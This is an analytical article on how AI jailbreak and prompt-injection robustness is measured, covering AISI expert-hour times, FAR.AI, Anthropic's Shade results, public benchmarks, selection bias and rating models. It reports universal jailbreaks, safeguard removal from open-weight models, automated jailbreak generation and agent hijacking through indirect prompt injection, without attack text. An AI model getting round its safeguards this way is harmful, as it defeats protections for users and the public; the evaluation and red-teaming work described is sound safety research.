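In November 2026, the launch post still showed the July results for four models. That month, FAR.AI published a separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a single attack. That success rate can't be compared with the leaderboard's prices, which measure the cost of searching for an attack, not how well a chosen one works. FAR.AI had left open-weight models out of the leaderboard's first version while it worked out a fair standard for them. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few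 hours to break an open-weight model.

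## Counting expert hours across successive models

FAR.AI's prices do not include the time of the expert who devises an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, does report its experts' time. These experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which AISI defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. They can adapt to the target as they go, so their hours cover the kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. But experts also learn from one model to the next, so an hour of their work this year may achieve as much as two hours did last year.

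### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

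The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But AISI did not name the two models or say whether one company made both, and models from different companies can differ a great deal in how long they take to break. Xander Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Some of the 40-fold gap could therefore be a difference between companies rather than a change over time.

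The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the kind of harm. Davies cited one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI warns that progress can seem rapid or very muted, depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

The ten minutes recorded for the older model also exclude the time spent inventing the attack, because the expert used one that was already public. The newer model required a new attack. AISI does not report how long the public attack took to invent. If it took five hours, breaking the older model from scratch would have taken 5 hours 10 minutes, compared with 7 hours for the newer one, an increase of about a third. The 40-fold figure is still a fair measure of how much longer an expert with access to public attacks needed on the newer model. It could quickly become outdated,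 however, because other attackers might need only minutes if someone published the seven-hour attack before the developer had blocked it.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rates of attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, though Davies noted that more capable models tended to do slightly better. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort companies put into safeguards, such as separate classifiers that screen conversations. The competition did not measure expert hours, so it cannot show what caused the 40-fold difference, but its results make a general rise in capability an unlikely explanation.

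### The 2026 figures

AISI announced no new series of jailbreak times on its blog between December 2025 and late October 2026. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI, which summarises AISI's tests in the safety reports it publishes with new models. These figures concern cyberattacks, so they do not extend the biology comparison.

OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final ones because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before those updates.

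AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the weaknesses AISI reported. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. The account of jailbreak testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes no AISI figure for the time needed to find a jailbreak.

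The latest public biology comparison is therefore the one from 2025. In cyber, AISI's experts were still breaking OpenAI's models within hours in mid-2026, but the two available results are loosely described and come from different conditions, so they do not establish a trend.

### What has to stay the same

The GPT-5.6 testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which real attackers can see. OpenAI describes no such access for AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Even if the testers had broken GPT-5.6 in three hours, it could still have been harder to break than GPT-5.5 for attackers without that access. Access to a model's weights makes an even larger difference, because an attacker can then remove safeguards directly. According to the summary of Davies's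 talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Automated tools can also do work that would otherwise take expert hours. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert who starts such a program and returns the next day may record one hour of work, although the attack ran all night. Evaluators therefore need to report computation as well as working time. They also need to distinguish working time from elapsed time, since three people working together for two hours spend six expert hours.

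The result also depends on who does the work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack. Some experts will already know an attack that nearly works, so evaluators have to record what the team knew at the start if tests are to be comparable.

There is no standard for how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The GPT-5.5 attack worked on every request OpenAI had supplied, while FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in a domain. If an attack on one model works on half the requests after two hours, three quarters after five and all of them after nine, the recorded time could be two, five or nine hours, depending on the threshold. Evaluators who log when the attack first worked on each request can later recalculate the time for a different threshold.

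Evaluators should also set the maximum length of the test in advance. A team that stops early on one model and persists on another will find more jailbreaks in the second, even if both are equally easy to break.

### How much one search can show

Keeping all these conditions the same would not remove luck. One expert may try the right idea in the first hour and another in the tenth. Suppose that, for a given team and model, the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that one takes at least *r* times as long as the other is

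2/(1 + *r*)

A difference of at least fourfold would therefore arise by luck 40% of the time, and one of at least 42-fold, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, about 5% of the time. AISI gives only one time for each model, so on this assumption its result is fairly good evidence that the newer model was harder to break but poor evidence of how much harder. The time taken by a systematic search would vary less, so the estimate would be more precise.

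Using more teams would narrow the uncertainty. If five independent teams attacked each model and the average times were one hour for one model and four hours for the other, the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 15. With ten teams per model, it would run from about 1.6 to 10, but few organisations could find twenty teams of comparable experts.

### When the attackers improve

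Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, AISI's attackers have also developed more sophisticated methods. Jailbreak times therefore reflect changes on both sides. Suppose last year's team broke the old model in one hour, and this year's team breaks the new model in four hours and the old one in half an hour. For this year's team, the new model takes eight times as long to break as the old one. Comparing this year's four hours with last year's one hour gives a ratio of only four, because the attackers also got faster.

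| | Last year's team | This year's team |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| New model | not tested | 4 hours |

The like-for-like comparison is in the right-hand column, where the same team needs eight times as long on the new model. The fourfold figure is too low because the team became twice as fast in the meantime:

4 = 8 × ½

If the team's improvement helped equally against both models, last year's team would have needed eight hours on the new one. That assumption could easily be wrong. For example, a technique for getting past classifiers would save a lot of time, but only on a model that has them. The eightfold ratio for this year's team doesn't depend on the assumption, because it uses only that team's times.

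Without a retest of earlier models, improvements in robustness may not show up in the expert hours. If the team doubles its speed every year, and each year's new model still takes four hours to break, the third model is four times as hard to break as the first, but the published times are the same.

OpenAI deliberately works with private red-teaming organisations that have tested several of its launches, know its policies and safeguards, and have refined their attacks over time. This makes sense for finding weaknesses before release, but each new model faces more practised attackers than the last, so its jailbreak times will understate any improvement in the safeguards.

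Machine hours have the same problem. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports about 200,000, but this figure covers only one measured part of the work and counts only the target model's computation. OpenAI also points out that its newer attacking models achieve more with the same computation, so the lower figure does not show that Astra faced a weaker search.

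### Known attacks in a retest

One objection to a retest is that the old model's weaknesses are no longer secret. This year's team may have broken it in half an hour by reusing last year's attack. The team would then look faster without being any better at finding new attacks, and the eightfold gain would be too high.

The numbers in the example still put bounds on how much harder the new model is to break. Suppose this year's team is at least as skilled as last year's, and that knowledge of old attacks can only save it time. Without that knowledge, this year's team would have needed between half an hour and one hour to break the old model. Ignoring luck, the new model would then be between four and eight times as hard to break.

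Whether known attacks count as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company deciding whether to keep offering the old model wants to know how quickly today's attackers can break it. Those attackers will certainly use known attacks, so half an hour is the right figure. A company that wants to know whether its new safeguards are better at resisting unfamiliar attacks needs a test that starts with no known attack on either model.

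OpenAI's tests of Astra show how large the distortion could be. The company built a fixed set of attacks by having other AI models try to break earlier GPT models. In one biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the requests and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI notes that low scores are expected for the older models because the attackers targeted earlier models. Half the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise them. But this does not correct for choosing attacks that exploit the older models' weaknesses.

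One remedy is to recruit teams that have attacked neither model and assign them to the models at random, as in the random-groups design for exams. These teams will still know the public attacks, so this mainly removes the effect of private knowledge from earlier tests.

Another remedy, which needs fewer teams, is to have each team attack both models, with a randomly chosen half of the teams starting with the old one. For example, a team that has attacked neither model might need 30 minutes on the old one or four hours on the new one, but half as long on whichever it attacks second because of what it learned from the first.

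| Order | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model first | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4 |
| New model first | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 16 |

Neither order gives the right answer, but the geometric mean of the two ratios does: √(4 × 16) = 8.

This works only if practice on either model cuts the time needed to break the other by the same proportion, which is doubtful for attacks. In the Gray Swan replay, attacks often transferred from the most robust model to weaker ones but rarely the other way. A team that has just broken the new model might therefore break the old one in three minutes. The second ratio would then be 80 and the geometric mean about 18. If the savings differ greatly between the two orders, the evaluator can count just each team's first attack, which brings the ratio back to eight but discards half the data.

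All these designs require access to the old model with its original safeguards, so developers have to preserve the classifiers and policies along with the model. Evaluators who keep several reference models may also be able to estimate statistically how much the attackers have improved.

### Tests that end without a break

If a team stops after ten hours without finding a jailbreak, the evaluator knows only that the time needed exceeds ten hours. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Recording it as a jailbreak at ten hours makes the model look weaker than it is, and leaving it out usually distorts the result more.

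Suppose five teams attack a model for up to ten hours each. Three succeed, after two, five and seven hours, and the other two fail. Assume again that the chance of success is the same in every hour, and let *m* be the average time to a jailbreak if nobody had to stop. A success after *t* hours has a probability density of (1/*m*)e^(−*t*/*m*), and the chance of lasting ten hours without a break is e^(−10/*m*). The teams spent 34 hours in total, so multiplying the five terms gives

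(1/*m*³) × e^(−34/*m*)

The results are most probable when *m* = 34/3, or 11.3 hours. This is the total hours spent, including those of the unsuccessful teams, divided by the number of jailbreaks.

| Treatment of the two unsuccessful tests | Estimated average time |
|---|---|
| Left out | 4.7 hours |
| Counted as jailbreaks at ten hours | 6.8 hours |
| Counted as lasting more than ten hours | 11.3 hours |

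The estimate of 11.3 hours is longer than any of the tests, so it relies heavily on assuming that the chance of success stays constant. If experts try their best ideas first, the chance falls and the true average is longer. The median is safer here because it doesn't depend on how long the two slowest teams would have needed. Three of the five teams had succeeded by the seventh hour, so the median is seven hours.

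The formula also assumes that teams stop for reasons unrelated to their chance of success, as they do when the limit is fixed in advance. If teams instead give up when they run out of ideas, the unsuccessful tests end when success has become unlikely, and the formula will underestimate the average time.

When nobody finds a jailbreak, the evaluator can report only a lower bound. By the rule of three, after a total of thirty hours without a jailbreak, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average time is at least ten hours. The $14,000 estimate in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is the same kind of bound.

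OpenAI reports that four organisations privately tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. It does not say how many hours they spent, so readers can't calculate a lower bound. The bound would be 53 hours if each organisation had spent 40 hours, and 533 hours if each had spent 400.

The criteria had also changed. In the private tests of GPT-5.6, an attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples, and OpenAI then examined it on longer tasks. For Astra, a qualifying jailbreak had to get around the policies without greatly reducing the model's ability to do the task. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added safeguards against them. A result of "no qualifying jailbreak" therefore does not mean that nobody got past the safeguards during development.

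### A common standard for biology

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 proposal from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, aims to make safeguard tests comparable across companies. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also calls for standard reporting of how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.

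Performance after a bypass matters because some jailbreaks also make a model less useful to the attacker. OpenAI measured this for an automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's fixes. If an evaluation reports only the time needed to find a jailbreak, without such figures, the jailbreak could be one that produces forbidden but useless answers.

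Under GovAI's proposal, companies would report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the safeguards can differ. OpenAI, for example, places fewer restrictions on vetted cybersecurity organisations and stricter ones on accounts it considers risky, so a single number of hours for "GPT-6 Astra" would be ambiguous. Companies would also report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, such as a published attack that cuts a seven-hour search to ten minutes.

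GovAI acknowledges in its proposal that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and leave out the rest of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. An attack that takes an expert seven hours may be impractical if the provider suspends the account after one. GovAI therefore outlines a framework for combining evaluation results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

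Shared benchmarks would make the fixed part of testing comparable, at least until developers train on them. Expert hours are harder to standardise because two companies can follow the same reporting rules and still employ attackers of very different skill. The companies could compare their models in hours only if one team attacked both models, or if both teams attacked at least one model in common.

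## Company safety reports and public trackers

Human experts improve with practice, but an automated attacker could in principle stay the same from one model to the next. Since late 2025, Anthropic has reported results from an automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, in its *system cards*, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. Shade uses indirect prompt injection to try to hijack Claude models while they work as agents. However, in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes Shade as a mix of search, reinforcement learning and human insight that continually gets better at exploiting models' weaknesses.

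### Shade from card to card

Anthropic gives each model two scores, one for a single attempt and one for 200. The 200-attempt score is a *k*-attempt rate, the share of goals that Shade reached at least once in 200 attempts. The single-attempt score is probably the average success rate over all 200 attempts, rather than the success rate on the first. The computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical interface, has 14 goals, so 200 attempts at each make 2,800. Every score below 1% in the four cards discussed here matches a whole number of successes out of 2,800, such as 20 for 0.71%. If Shade improves over the 200 attempts, this average is higher than its success rate on the first.

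The table follows the computer-use test through those four cards, with the models' extended thinking switched off.

| Group | System card | Attacker | Target | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 1 attempt, safeguards on | 200 attempts, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 | original | Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 85.7% | 18.9% | 92.9% |
| A | Opus 4.5 | original | Opus 4.5 | 0.71% | 28.6% | 0.32% | 14.3% |
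| A | Opus 4.6 | original | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 7.1% | | |
| B | Opus 4.6 | stronger | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 92.9% | 12.8% | 71.4% |
| B | Opus 4.6 | stronger | Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 85.7% | 18.8% | 71.4% |
| B | Opus 4.6 | stronger | Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 85.7% | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| B | Mythos Preview | stronger | Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 64.3% | 8.6% | 50.0% |
| B | Mythos Preview | stronger | Mythos Preview | 0.39% | 14.3% | 0.36% | 14.3% |
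| B | Opus 4.8 | stronger | Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 64.3% | 6.3% | 78.6% |
| B | Opus 4.8 | stronger | Opus 4.7 | 0.39% | 21.4% | 0.50% | 35.7% |
| B | Opus 4.8 | stronger | Opus 4.8 | 6.2% | 64.3% | 3.8% | 64.3% |

Readers can compare scores measured without safeguards within group A or within group B, but not between the groups. They can safely compare scores measured with safeguards only when the scores come from the same card. For example, Sonnet 4.6's scores without safeguards are the same in the last two cards, but its 200-attempt score with safeguards rose from 50.0% to 78.6%, probably because Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

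Anthropic introduced the stronger attacker because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had withstood every attempt by the original one. Three models faced both attackers, forming a small bridge study. With *a* = 1 in the response model, the new attacker's attempts were 4.3 units harder to withstand than the original's for Opus 4.5, 4.5 units harder for Opus 4.6, and 0.5 units easier for Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the attacker therefore reversed the order of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 when extended thinking was off. Sonnet had looked much weaker, but now it looked stronger, with 19.0% of attack attempts succeeding against it compared with 35.4% against Opus. With extended thinking on, Opus stayed ahead, at 28.0% compared with Sonnet's 41.8%. No single correction can put the old and new scores on one scale, because the correction needed differs by model. Gray Swan may have developed the new attacker mainly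 against Opus 4.5, which would explain why the success rate rose so much against Opus but did not rise against Sonnet.

The 200-attempt scores are also imprecise, because there are only 14 goals and each is worth 7.1 points. A score of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 77%. With thinking on, Opus 4.8's score was higher with safeguards than without. In the model's card, Anthropic attributes this to a single goal, which Shade reached in one of 200 attempts with safeguards and in none of 200 without them. Larger gaps are more informative. Without thinking or safeguards, Shade reached nine goals against Opus 4.8 and three against Opus 4.7. If the two models were equally resistant, a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time. With thinking on, the counts were seven and one, so Opus 4.8 was probably easier to hijack.

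Anthropic appears to copy older models' scores from card to card instead of testing the models again. The Mythos Preview card lists exactly the same scores for Opus 4.6 as the Opus 4.6 card, and fresh runs would almost certainly have differed a little. Copied scores remain comparable if the attacker is frozen. But if Shade kept improving after the Opus 4.6 card, only the newer models faced the improved version, and group B makes the older models look too resistant compared with the newer ones.

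Shade's coding test saturated sooner. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in every condition, so no later model could do better. Mythos Preview's rate was 2.5% after 200 attempts with thinking off, but this appears to represent one goal out of 40, so it is not evidence that the model is more vulnerable. Opus 4.8 then had a rate of 17.4% per attempt with thinking off. The increase from Opus 4.6's 0% could mean that the model is more vulnerable or that the attacker is stronger. Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 and calls the result with safeguards a slight regression.

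### One benchmark, several numbers

The cards also include results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. In the Opus 4.6 card, however, Anthropic puts the 100-attempt rate for Opus 4.5 at 16.5%.

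The same model's result fell from 63% in the earlier card to 16.5% in the later one. Between the two cards, Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors, and Anthropic stopped reporting attacks by malicious users, which one of the earlier card's two charts had included. Either change could account for much of the drop. The like-for-like change to Opus 4.6 is from 16.5% to 14.8%, which Anthropic calls comparable. Comparing Opus 4.6 with the 63% figure would make the improvement look fourfold.

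The news site VentureBeat also confused the two tests, presenting the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% as Shade's results in coding. Anthropic's figures for Shade in coding, with extended thinking on, were 0.3% per attempt and 10% after 200 attempts.

By July 2026, the number of attempts had changed too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. These rates can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier 100-attempt rates.

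It has become harder to define which model an attack test measures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In earlier versions of Fable, the safeguards passed some requests to a fallback model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in the tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback. If so, Fable 5.1's score depends on how resistant the fallback is and how often the safeguards switch to it. Anthropic could then change the score by replacing the fallback, without altering Fable itself.

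### OpenAI and Google

No equivalent series exists for OpenAI or Google. An early-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published how attack success grows from one attempt to 200 and how it changes when safeguards are on, while the other two published neither. The refusal rates and GPU-hours that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra measure different things and cannot be converted into *k*-attempt rates.

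An outside tester can more easily run the same attacks against several companies' models, as Gray Swan does with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The Decoder reports attack success rates of up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared with 63% for Opus 4.5. As with any saved attacks, the results depend on how Gray Swan chose them.

### Attacks chosen because they beat one model

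Anthropic's browser tests show how much that choice can matter. Anthropic changed the test in each of the four cards. For Opus 4.5, an attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and an AI model judged the results. For Opus 4.6, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, and a program checked the results. Newer models then scored close to zero, so Anthropic had professional red-teamers find attacks that worked on Opus 4.6 and replayed those attacks on other models. It later did the same with attacks that worked on Opus 4.7.

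The table gives the share of environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, with thinking on and without safeguards.

| Target | Attacks found on Opus 4.6 (148 environments) | Attacks found on Opus 4.7 (129 environments) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | |
| Opus 4.7 | | 78.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 76.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 14.0% |

The model that the red-teamers used to find the attacks has the highest rate in both columns. Selecting attacks that worked on that model would produce this pattern even if all the models were equally resistant. Anthropic acknowledges that attacks found on one model may miss weaknesses specific to another.

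Suppose models A, B and C each fail against 100 of 1,000 possible attacks. Fifty attacks work on all three models, and each model has 50 more that work on it alone. All three models are equally vulnerable, but a benchmark built from successful attacks can rank them in any order.

| Attacks in the benchmark | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that beat A | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All that beat B | 50% | 100% | 50% |
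| All that beat A or B | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Collecting the attacks against model B instead of model A reverses the gap between their scores. Collecting them against both makes the two scores equal, but makes C look twice as resistant as either. A newly released model is usually in C's position, because the attacks were collected before it existed. A benchmark built from attacks that succeeded on older models can therefore show steady progress even if each new model is as vulnerable as the last.

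The direction of the bias is usually known, which makes some comparisons more informative than others. Opus 4.8's rate was 15 points lower than Opus 4.7's, but selection alone could have caused this, and Opus 4.8 did worse in the computer-use test, where Shade attacked both models directly. Sonnet 4.6 failed on 50.7% of individual attempts, compared with 40.0% for Opus 4.7. Selection should have favoured Sonnet, so this is fairly good evidence that Sonnet was weaker in these browser environments.

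Attacks found on Opus 4.6 broke Mythos Preview in one environment out of 148 (first column), while attacks found on Opus 4.7 broke it in 18 out of 129 (second column). Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview were both evaluated on both tests, so they can serve as reference models, but their results give different estimates of how much harder the second test was. With *a* = 1 and each environment treated as one item, the estimated increase in difficulty is 0.9 units for Sonnet and 3.2 for Mythos. The Mythos estimate is rough because it depends on a single broken environment in the first test.

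The same caution applies to Opus 5's 0% attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder described as a possible solution to browser-based prompt injection. The set built against Opus 4.7 also had 129 scenarios. If this was the same set, its attacks were two Opus releases old and had already failed every time against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on and thinking off. A search aimed at Opus 5 itself might still find attacks that work.

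This bias had appeared years earlier in benchmarks of language understanding. In 2021, Jason Phang and colleagues filtered test questions with 18 different models, each time keeping the questions that were difficult for the model used as the filter. The filtered sets were harder for models in general, but the models' ranking depended heavily on which one had been the filter. In smaller experiments on two datasets of questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score dropped disproportionately.

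Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered sets contained unusually many questions on which human annotators disagreed. Sets of saved attacks can similarly include failed attacks that the judge wrongly marked as successful.

One remedy is to compare two models only on attacks found against a third. In the example, A and B each fail against half of the attacks that succeed against C, so they correctly get equal scores. This works only if A and B are equally similar to C. For instance, attacks found on Opus 4.7 may transfer better to another Claude model than to an OpenAI model.

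For its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, Gray Swan instead keeps attacks that worked on several models. In the example, that would leave only the 50 shared attacks, and all three models would fail every time. The ranking would no longer depend on one source model, but the benchmark would miss weaknesses specific to each model. It could also still favour a new model that differs from all those Gray Swan tried the attacks on.

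### Three public instruments

Gray Swan, Artificial Analysis and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, each publish safety scores for models from many companies. They freeze and update different parts of their tests.

| | What stays fixed | What changes | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Private test items | New competitions supply attacks, and some benchmarks get new versions | Gray Swan runs each new release and dates its measurements |
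| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | The results published at launch | A live leaderboard adds models, and later versions will add harms and attack techniques | First version, so there are no earlier scores to rerun |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, v0.5 | The ordinary prompts, the attacks and the judge | Version 1.0 is due to bring more attacks and a more accurate judge | First version, so there are no earlier scores to rerun |

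Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and each includes 54 models. The score is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

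A single attempt is a clear unit that takes few resources to test, but it does not measure how well a model withstands repeated attempts. A 1.4% success rate on one attempt could mean anything from 1.4% to 76% after 100 independent attempts, depending on how success varies between goals. Comparing low rates also requires large samples. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% on the chemical test, and reliably distinguishing that from Astra's 1.4% would take about 3,500 independent attempts on each model, or fewer if the same attacks tend to succeed on both.

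Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents developers from investigating odd results. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, extended thinking raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, although it had made earlier Claude models more robust. Anthropic could not find out why, because it had no access to the scenarios or to its model's responses.

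The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan has held 19 of them since September 2024. In the one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan hides the models' identities from participants so that a model's reputation doesn't influence who attacks it or how hard they try. But once Gray Swan turns successful attacks into test items, the models on which participants found them are in the position of A and B, and later releases are in that of C. Gray Swan could measure that bias by publishing each model's score separately for attacks found on that model and attacks found on others.

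The tracker's prompt injection benchmark is already at version 2.0. To link scores across versions, Gray Swan would need to retest some older models, ideally open-weight ones.

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with results for 56 models. The index combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial evaluation, and it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results in an article and current results on a separate leaderboard, so readers can at least tell whether a published score has changed.

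The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight. A single score can hide large differences in safety. If the index were a weighted average in which refusals counted double, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model that refused 90% and answered 88% would get the same score, even though it would comply with ten times as many harmful requests.

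Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure what a motivated attacker could obtain, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. However, the index then compares some models that have classifiers with others that don't, so a closed model may outscore an open one because of its classifiers rather than its training.

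MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the third instrument, a benchmark that tests a system on ordinary harmful prompts, then with a standard set of jailbreaks, and reports the fall in its safety score as the *Resilience Gap*. In version 0.5, the score fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade under attack. Across five models that also accept images, the average fall was 25.27 points.

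The gap measures how much the attacks add to a system's ordinary failures, but it is a poor basis for ranking systems. A system that falls from 95% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 45%, yet it is safer both with and without the attacks. Equally strong attacks also produce different gaps depending on the starting score. In the response model with *a* = 1, attacks that add two units of difficulty lower a score of 99% to 93%, a gap of 6 points, and a score of 73% to 27%, a gap of 46 points. Publishing both scores along with the gap avoids these problems.

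MLCommons uses the same judge for the ordinary and the attacked responses. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, its false positives cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but the gap still shrinks:

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% would measure a true gap of 20 points as 12. A better judge, with rates of 95% and 5%, would measure it as 18. The more accurate judge planned for version 1.0 could therefore make an unchanged system look less resilient than it did under version 0.5. MLCommons could isolate this effect by rescoring the version 0.5 responses with the new judge.

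## Estimating attacker strength and model resistance together

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the target, which is why a new version of Shade could reverse the ranking of two Claude models. When several attackers have each been run against several targets, evaluators can estimate attacker strength and model resistance from the same results. They treat each attack run as a contest between attacker and target, much as chess federations use games against shared opponents to compare players who have never met.

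### RedTeam Arena

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, tried this in a game it launched in September 2024. The site drew a model and a forbidden word, and the player had to talk the model into saying the word. The launch post, LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), explains how the site rated players, models and words together. It assumed that

logit P(player wins) = player − model − word

The *logit* of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Each term on the right is a score estimated from the results. The site scores models and words separately, which takes far less data than rating every combination as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 500 words, it has to estimate 520 scores instead of 10,000. Rating combinations also wouldn't show whether an opponent was hard to beat because of the model or because of the word.

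The site updated the scores after each round. Suppose the scores gave a player a 25% chance of winning and the player won. The result is 0.75 above the prediction, so the player's score rises by 0.75 times a fixed step, and the scores of the model and the word each fall by the same amount. Without the word score, this is the *Elo* update used in chess. The post also counts a forfeit as a win for the player, which may be a mistake, since players could then raise their scores by giving up.

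Updating ratings after every round gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose ability changes, but an unchanged AI model has a fixed resistance, so it makes more sense to fit all the results at once. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for Game Arena, where AI models play chess, poker and eight other games against each other.

### One formula for chess, exams and attacks

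Without the word score, the formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

logit P(break) = *s* − *r*

Here *s* is the attacker's strength and *r* is the target's resistance. This is the response model used for attacks so far, with *a* = 1 and the attacker's strength replacing the difficulty of a single attack. An attacker whose strength exceeds the target's resistance by one unit breaks the target 73% of the time. Elo ratings express the same model on another scale, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. One unit is 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, by the conversion in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026).

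Unlike a chess player, an AI model that both attacks and defends needs two ratings, one for each role, because a strong attacker may itself resist attacks poorly. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models duel by setting each other puzzles, similarly points out that a model's ability to solve hard puzzles need not match its ability to set them.

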